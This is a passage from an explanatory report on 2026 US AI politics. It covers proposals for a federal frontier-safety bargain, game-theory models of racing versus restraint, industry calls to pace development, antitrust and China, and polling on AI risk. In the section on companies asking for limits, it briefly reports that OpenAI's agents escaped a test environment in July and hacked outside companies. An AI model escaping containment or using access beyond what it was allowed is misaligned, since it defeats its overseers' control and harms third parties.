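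The policy writer Dean Ball suggested a version that would turn California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thinks AI safety advocates would need more, since they already have SB 53 and see little risk of losing it. At a minimum, he would add light-touch testing before a model's release or basic regulation of the companies as a whole. The Tech Right would have to accept these rules in exchange for one national standard, which would replace state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where conflicting rules seem likely.

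AI safety advocates would also have to keep other groups' demands out of the bill, and their allies would bear much of the loss. A child safety group or union could lose state laws it had fought for and get nothing in return, although Leicht suggests that Congress could handle some of these issues in separate bills. He admits that this would hurt advocates within their coalition. He wants the talks to stay private until a bill looks likely to pass, and he wants the groups with the closest ties to allies to voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they will not fight it. That might work once, but a union that found out would have good reason not to trust those groups again.

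Leicht thinks the Tech Right and AI safety advocates should both want to stop fighting because both are losing influence. The Tech Right does best on issues that few voters care about, and AI is no longer one of them. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht suggests that the Tech Right's leaders attack AI safety advocates partly because attacking Republicans worried about jobs or children would start a fight inside their own party. He still wants the Tech Right to survive, because he expects populists with a weaker grasp of the technology would replace it and thinks the split among Republicans gives outsiders room to bargain. He concedes that someone who thinks slower deployment would make AI safer might prefer the populists.

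Leicht has since pressed the Tech Right to compromise too. *Failing the Future* (2026) argues that blocking every law leaves the movement without a policy of its own when a serious accident or a bad poll forces politicians to act. He suggests a law with independent oversight and help for workers, which moderates could defend against populists in 2028.

### Why Leicht opposed waiting, and what 2026 can test

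Leicht (2025), in *The Night Before Preemption*, argues that the public's growing hostility to AI would weaken the Tech Right but would not strengthen AI safety advocates, many of whom thought time was on their side. Child safety groups, unions and AI safety advocates can easily unite against a moratorium that would wipe out the laws they each favour, but they have much less reason to unite behind a rule on frontier models. If lawmakers have to drop a clause from a nearly finished bill, the frontier clause is likely to go first, because few voters would miss it. Leicht adds that delay can stop the Tech Right from getting its law but does not produce a safety law.

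He feared that Leading the Future would make this worse. The super PAC could call congressional offices, mention its $100 million and list groups to avoid. That might scare politicians away from AI safety, though not from child safety, which voters care about. Popular groups might then stop inviting AI safety advocates to their meetings.

Events since October 2025 have been mixed for this argument. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws without a federal deal, and Illinois went beyond disclosure to require audits, but Congress could still override these laws. A 2026 federal draft, GAAIA, came close to Leicht's bargain. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. If LawAI is right, holding out for better terms was reasonable.

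Leicht's view of the timing also changed. In October 2025 he expected the opportunities for frontier policy to shrink after the midterms. By January, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) advised people to prepare for a brief opportunity just after them. He added that congressional Democrats had little reason to hurry because they could probably get any law on offer in the next Congress, on better terms and with more of the credit. For that moment, he advised building frontier safety into popular causes. A child safety law, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots instead of age checks. This is closer to coalition politics than his 2025 essays, although he still wants specialists to choose the demands.

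Several of his predictions can be checked against the 2026 results:

- **Deadlock in Congress.** He expected no federal preemption law before the midterms, and none passed.
- **Alex Bores.** He thought Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor whom Leading the Future had targeted, would probably lose a crowded congressional primary in New York.
- **A quiet election.** In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview before the midterms, he said they might still be "fairly quiet" on AI. He had also predicted that other issues would make it hard to tell what the results meant for AI policy.
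- **Money.** In October 2025 he doubted that AI safety donors could match Leading the Future. By Gage's count, super PACs on the AI Safety and AI Populist side in fact reported more federal election spending than those on the Tech Right. His related claim, that donors could not protect every lawmaker who felt threatened, is harder to test.

His most important prediction, which the November results cannot test, is that Congress will have a short time to act on AI in 2027 before presidential primary candidates decide they would rather campaign on the issue than settle it.

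## Whether competition makes restraint impossible

US law does not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and a company's promise to hold back binds only that company. Many people in industry and government conclude that restraint cannot work, however much the public wants it, because someone else will build what a cautious developer refuses to build. If they are right, it hardly matters whether advocates organise a movement or negotiate a deal.

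### The case that rivalry defeats restraint

A laboratory that holds back a model for six months loses customers to rivals that did not wait. Investors and researchers may leave too, because they want to be with the leader. Training the next model takes a great deal of money, and a company that falls behind may never catch up. The delay protects nobody if a less careful competitor releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. The sums at stake add to the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) ties roughly 40% of the American stock market to hopes for AI. Quartz reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the trillions of dollars to be made from AI a "trap".

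Countries face a similar problem, with military power at stake as well as money. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed new warnings about AI and said "Whoever wins AI wins". American companies and officials fear that if the United States slows down alone, China will take the lead. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and no American law can recall a model once copies have spread around the world.

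Opponents of restriction also point out that a delay would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei wants to slow down, but this concern is personal for him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The industry complains that fifty state legislatures will produce fifty sets of rules. Trump made the same argument in his December 2025 order on state AI laws and added that start-ups would suffer most. This is a weak objection to the frontier AI laws passed so far, though it may be true of laws on hiring software or chatbots. California's and New York's frontier laws are nearly alike, and neither covers start-ups. Amodei, who runs one of the few companies they do cover, wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz,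 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Delayed cures and conflicting state laws would be drawbacks of restraint, but only the claims about rivals imply that restraint is impossible. A simple game-theory model shows what those claims assume.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

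Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival restrains, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining; if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated.

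The result depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may end up with a system it cannot control, so suppose that racing alone is worth only 2. A developer that expects restraint from the other now does better to show restraint too, earning 3 instead of 2, but if it expects the other to race, it still does better to race, earning 1 instead of 0. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to do so.

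Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. A developer's average payoff is 3*p* if it restrains and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Restraint has the higher average payoff when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so the developer must believe that *p* is greater than one half.

With a penalty of 2 for racing subtracted from the original payoffs, a developer gets 2 if it races alone and −1 if both race. It does better by showing restraint, getting 3 instead of 2 if its rival also shows restraint and 0 instead of −1 if its rival races, so it no longer needs to guess what its rival will do.

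| Version of the game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Unsafe victory worth less | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Penalty of 2 for racing | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

A law can impose the penalty. In the original game, any penalty above 1 is enough, but a trivial fine would not change the players' choices. California's maximum fine is so small compared with a covered company's revenue that it probably cannot outweigh the gains from winning. A national law also applies only to players in its jurisdiction. If the other player is abroad, the law may leave the domestic company as the only one showing restraint, with a payoff of 0.

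Verification makes penalties credible. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 becomes an expected penalty of 1, and developers no longer do better by showing restraint than by racing. In the assurance game, verification also raises *p*, because developers can see that their rivals are keeping their word.

Public pressure can work without a statute. The stigma that Geoffrey Miller hopes for would penalize developers by driving away staff, customers and investors. Campaigners can also persuade developers and governments that an unsafe victory is worth less than they thought, which turns the first game into the second. Voters also influence whether legislators pass a penalty, although each citizen is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. But American customers and voters have little influence over a Chinese lab.

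Real developers also have more than one rival. Suppose a developer benefits from restraint only if every rival restrains, and each rival does so with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. With one rival, the chance of restraint is 80%, well above one half. With four, the chance that all of them restrain is about 41%, and racing is again the better choice.

### What the race models add

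*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same worry as a race among any number of teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety precautions, builds the first powerful AI. That team's level of safety is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster would be equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team minds if a rival succeeds safely.

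"Racing to the Precipice" found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins. In a simple case, skill ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if two teams value a rival's safe success half as much as their own, both take full precautions.

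A more surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the simple case with full enmity, if every team knows every team's skill, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. With two teams the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. With five teams the average lead is one sixth, and the chance of disaster is about 83%.

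This result is a reason to be careful about what a disclosure law makes public, but not a reason to reject transparency. The teams in the model learn who is ahead, whereas an inspector's report can show whether a rival is taking precautions, and in an assurance game that knowledge makes restraint worthwhile. The model also leaves out treaties, penalties and repeated dealings between the teams, so it cannot show that nobody could enforce rules on the race.

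Katja Grace doubts that AI developers are in an arms race. An arms race makes sense if the winner ends up better off than the loser, but a country gains nothing by being first to build a weapon that is likely to kill its builder too. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that racing a careless rival is sensible only under certain conditions. For example, the careful side's AI must be much safer, and its speed must not push the rival to go faster. In a shorter version for Time, Grace compares AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore, each tempted to sprint before someone clumsier does, even though they may all fall in.

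AI companies are behaving as if they were in a race. Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that this doesn't mean going fast serves even their own selfish interests, because people can compete hard for something that isn't worth winning.

Grace also argues that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies. For decades, regulators kept researchers from testing vaccines against group A streptococcus in people, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Many countries have declined to pursue genetic modification of human embryos, without any treaty and despite the advantage it might give them. These cases show that restraint does not always need a formal agreement. They are weaker evidence about AI, because generals want it as much as doctors do and it already earns companies large revenues.

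The argument from rivalry therefore depends partly on a factual judgement about danger. Someone who values an unsafe victory at 4 will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who values it at 2 will see an assurance game. If a race between both sides is worse than being left behind, restraint is the better choice even when the rival races.

### The companies ask for limits

In 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies said they would rather slow down together. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July and has 1,324 signatures, according to Willison, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they want the US government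 to support an international effort to develop these tools.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees' letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter was not a staff revolt either, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sharply accelerated progress since roughly the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

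1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like the access employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

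Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, replied that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said much the same. In the original game, a company that followed this advice while its rival kept going would get 0, and the rival would get 4.

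On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. The White House had offered it as a voluntary deal, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord may make each signatory a little more confident that the others will keep the promise, but it adds no legal penalty for breaking it.

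On 30 November Amodei asked for a federal law, arguing that only a legal duty would bind every AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could stop them from training or releasing a dangerous model.

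Other leaders spoke up at about the same time, but mostly for their own plans. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a major donor to Leading the Future, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The National Review was more critical, and its article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. By 2 December, eleven weeks after the September essay, Congress had passed no new law.

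### Whether the calls are self-serving

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but that would crush the many businesses adapting small models for their own use.

People on the left share some of this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. Karpf also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

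The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Sacks is right that paperwork burdens small companies more, although a revenue threshold like California's would exempt most of them. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because waiting most hurts the company whose new model would help most in building the next one. The limit could still protect Anthropic if it stopped rivals from catching up.

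Companies' voluntary actions are better evidence of their sincerity, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI paused its own training after the July incident. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. It also follows a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). So competition has not made restraint impossible, even for a company acting alone. But these delays last weeks, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to require of every company.

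Some companies' safety policies also depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. In effect, each company promises restraint as long as the others are restrained too. That is reasonable in an assurance game, but it means that one reckless developer could weaken everyone's precautions.

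### The antitrust problem

Even companies that trust one another may not be free to slow down together, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the leaders' public exchange on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

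Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. American law has long protected competitors who jointly lobby the government. The suit therefore threatens private agreements far more than it threatens a campaign for a statute.

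Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. That suspicion has some basis, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also find ways to keep prices high. A law that sets the same limits for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would also make the companies depend on legislators whom some of them have spent heavily to influence.

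### China

A federal law could resolve the competition between American companies without resolving the one between countries. Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to combine talks with export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's answer as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

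By that reasoning, a country six months ahead can use up to six months for extra safety precautions and still finish first. The argument gets weaker as the lead shrinks, and open-weight Chinese models are shrinking it. The two halves of the policy are also in tension, because export controls reduce what China can gain by racing but may also increase enmity, which makes races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

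Chinese officials have said repeatedly that they want international rules on AI. At Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 about disorderly competition between countries over AI, and in July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. A month later, though, the Chinese government adopted a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

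These statements are easy to make, and none of them commits China to slow down, but they are evidence against the assumption that Chinese leaders see no danger and would race whatever others did. In September 2026 the United States went further and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei notes with approval. The hotline does not limit anyone's research, but it lets each government begin to learn whether the other tells the truth about accidents. They would need to know this before trusting each other with larger agreements.

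### What arms control suggests

Rival governments have limited valuable weapons before, sometimes under public pressure. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests is a useful comparison because bitter enemies signed it during an arms race.

Public pressure against nuclear testing began after fallout from a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists then found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women went on a one-day strike for peace. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

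In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the women's movement, Linus Pauling and the campaign group SANE most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Protest was not the only cause, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments.

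The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, the harm that had brought people into the streets, but it did not stop the arms race. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to tell them apart from earthquakes. Both countries then moved their tests underground and continued for more than 25 years, while the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but the treaty remained in force without them.

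An AI treaty could leave a gap like the one the nuclear test ban left for underground testing. Governments might agree to limit the largest training runs because they can find the data centres that frontier training needs. It would be much harder for them to see how companies use unreleased models. If companies kept their strongest systems for internal research, the treaty could leave the most dangerous part of the race untouched. This is one reason the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies would matter more than rules on public releases. An AI campaign also lacks anything as simple and frightening as strontium in a child's tooth, although the July hacking incident alarmed the industry itself to some extent.

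The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what public pressure can achieve when the great powers stay out. A coalition of charities and mine survivors campaigned for it, and more than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still made the weapon disreputable and helped to cut its use and trade. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave. Each borders Russia or its ally Belarus, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine they were no longer willing to give up a weapon that Russia had kept.

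## What the public says about AI risk

Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 nuclear test ban, and many AI safety advocates hope that public fear of AI can have a similar effect. Americans are clearly uneasy about AI, but people who cite polls often conflate four different things: general unease, worry about jobs and daily life, worry about human survival, and support for particular rules. A nurse who expects AI to cut hospital staff may never have thought about extinction, and someone who fears extinction may dislike the proposed rules.

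### How pollsters choose whom to ask

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys for the research site Our World in Data. The pollsters asked about AI in different ways, but each found more people with a negative view than a positive one. In October 2026, for example, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good".

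All five pollsters used probability samples, meaning they drew people at random from the population. Quinnipiac University calls randomly generated phone numbers. The other four use online panels that recruit their members at random, mostly by post.

Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3% agreed. Pollsters can weight volunteers' answers to match the population in age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for people who click through a survey without reading it. Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. An opt-in poll that finds two-thirds of people in favour of a rule is unlikely to be wrong by as large a factor,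 but a random sample is still better evidence.

Random recruitment also has a weakness, because people who agree to join a survey panel may feel differently about technology from those who don't. Park's *Methodology* (2026) explains that Pew writes to randomly chosen addresses and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. Of the panel members Pew asked to take its October 2026 survey, 88% did so, but the response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts the people who ignored the first letter or later left the panel. The survey's margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points accounts for chance in who is selected, but not for any difference between people who join and people who don't.

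### General unease

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It asked 3,488 adults this question in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
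| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of people who are more concerned has hardly moved since, and the two-point rise in the last year could be chance. The comparison with 2021 is slightly rough because Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year and began with a short definition.

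Opinion can change while this line stays flat, because someone who was a little more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Answers to other questions have changed more. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), which covers a Pew survey of 5,273 adults conducted from 12 to 18 October, reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. The share who expect it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years has also risen sharply, with young adults driving the rise. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) reports that people are especially wary of what AI will do to the news and to human relationships.

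Many people give a mixed answer when a survey offers one. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In that survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 17% expected a positive one, and 32% expected equal amounts of both. A majority, 57%, expected a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy.

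Unease about AI also falls short of the moral condemnation that Geoffrey Miller hopes will drive staff and investors away from AI developers. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults through a commercial online panel in October 2025. Just over a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and about half disagreed. Only 24% saw the creation of AI as a matter of right and wrong. Respondents had read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars and music recommendations, so they might judge superintelligence more harshly. But Miller's campaign would still have to persuade most people that creating AI is a moral issue.

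### Jobs and daily life

Views of AI's practical effects have worsened quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, repeated several questions from April 2025:

- **Daily life.** The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. It was 53% when Quinnipiac asked again in September.
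- **Education.** The share who expected more harm than good rose from 54% to 64%.
- **Jobs in general.** The share who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.
- **People's own jobs.** Among people in work, the share who were somewhat or very concerned that AI would make their job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

Most people expect AI to shrink the job market, but most workers are not worried about their own job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found somewhat more personal worry, with 41% of workers at least somewhat worried, but it asked about reduced hours as well as lost jobs. A union organiser may find that members agree that AI threatens jobs but don't feel the threat is urgent for them.

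Young people could be an exception. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected fewer jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Generation Z also rated their own knowledge of AI much more highly than boomers did. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that concern is rising and excitement is falling in the same generation. These findings give some support to Humans in Control's plan to recruit on campuses.

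Opposition to data centres seems to be largely about daily life too. In March, respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list had no option for the dangers of AI itself, so it is unclear how many opponents had those in mind. A developer could address all three listed complaints with cheaper power and better cooling, without changing the AI models the data centre runs.

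### Human survival

In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the poll's headline combines the first two groups.

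Seventy-three percent is a very high number for so extreme a danger, but people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Someone who gives extinction a one in a thousand chance could reasonably be very concerned, as could someone who expects it within a decade. The word "potentially" also makes it easier to agree. The 73% take the possibility seriously, but the question doesn't show how many of them expect it to happen.

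Timing may also have raised the figure. Quinnipiac released the poll on 30 September, less than three weeks after Dario Amodei's essay and after a summer of news about escaped AI agents. The change in opinion is hard to measure because earlier pollsters asked different questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 37% of adults told the polling company YouGov in March 2025 that they were concerned AI could end the human race. The gap between 37% and 73% is therefore not a reliable measure of growth over 18 months. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which uses the company's own opt-in panel figures going back to 2023, suggests that concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives.

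People worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll the same month, reports that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people. AI safety measures address both dangers. They include tests for misuse, such as checking whether a model can help build a biological weapon. A campaign that talked only about losing control of AI would omit the danger that more people put first.

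### Support for rules, from mild to severe

Support for regulating AI in general is broad. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 13% thought it was doing enough. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a wider choice of answers, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In a Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, respondents saw regulation as urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

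A legislator can learn little from these answers about which law to pass. In September, 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. People who want a disclosure law and people who want a ban could both agree with that.

Another question in the September Quinnipiac University Poll is more useful because it names a specific policy and a possible drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. Such a rule would be stricter than the frontier AI laws that American states have passed, including Illinois's audit law. The public therefore wants stricter rules than its legislatures have passed, or at least does not object to them.

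Most people also think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The pace was about right for 27% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said it was too fast.

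In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim as important, so they didn't have to choose between them. Still, people who oppose a slowdown because China might win are prioritizing the aim that the fewest respondents rated highly.

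More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. In September, Quinnipiac offered respondents four statements about what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly summarized its own September poll as showing that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

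A year earlier, a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such measures and organised the 2023 pause letter. Wording probably explains part of the gap between 64% and 30%, since Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a milder option.

The institute's survey is also the main source for opinion on the most advanced AI. Respondents were given short definitions of "expert-level" AI and "superhuman" AI, which is close to superintelligence. For superhuman AI, 64% said that it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. For expert-level AI, 40% wanted to wait for proof and 17% wanted it never to be built. Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible. In its full analysis, the Future of Life Institute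 (2025) reports that a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway.

The sponsor's campaigning is a reason to treat the survey with caution, but not to dismiss it. On regulation in general, where independent polls exist, the institute found 73% support, almost the same as Quinnipiac's figure. The larger difficulty is that people can mean different things by waiting for proof. The same answer could come from someone who expects researchers to prove superhuman AI safe within a year or two and would accept a short delay, or from someone who thinks no such proof is possible and is in effect asking for a ban. The institute has asked independent researchers to run more surveys on the subject.

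The public does not want AI companies to settle these questions. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and AI companies fourth. A slowdown is popular, but many voters will doubt the motives of executives who call for one.

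### People who use AI also want rules

American surveys so far provide little evidence that using AI makes people stop worrying about it, as supporters of fast development sometimes hope it will. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and expectations of harm rose too.

Most people who have used AI tools, not just those who haven't, think the government should do more to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 27% had never used AI tools. Even if every non-user was among the 74%, users would account for the other 47 percentage points. Users made up about 73% of the sample, so at least 64% of them thought the government should do more.

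Many people who know a lot about AI or are enthusiastic about it still worry about it or want more rules. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still said the government had done too little.

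### Other countries

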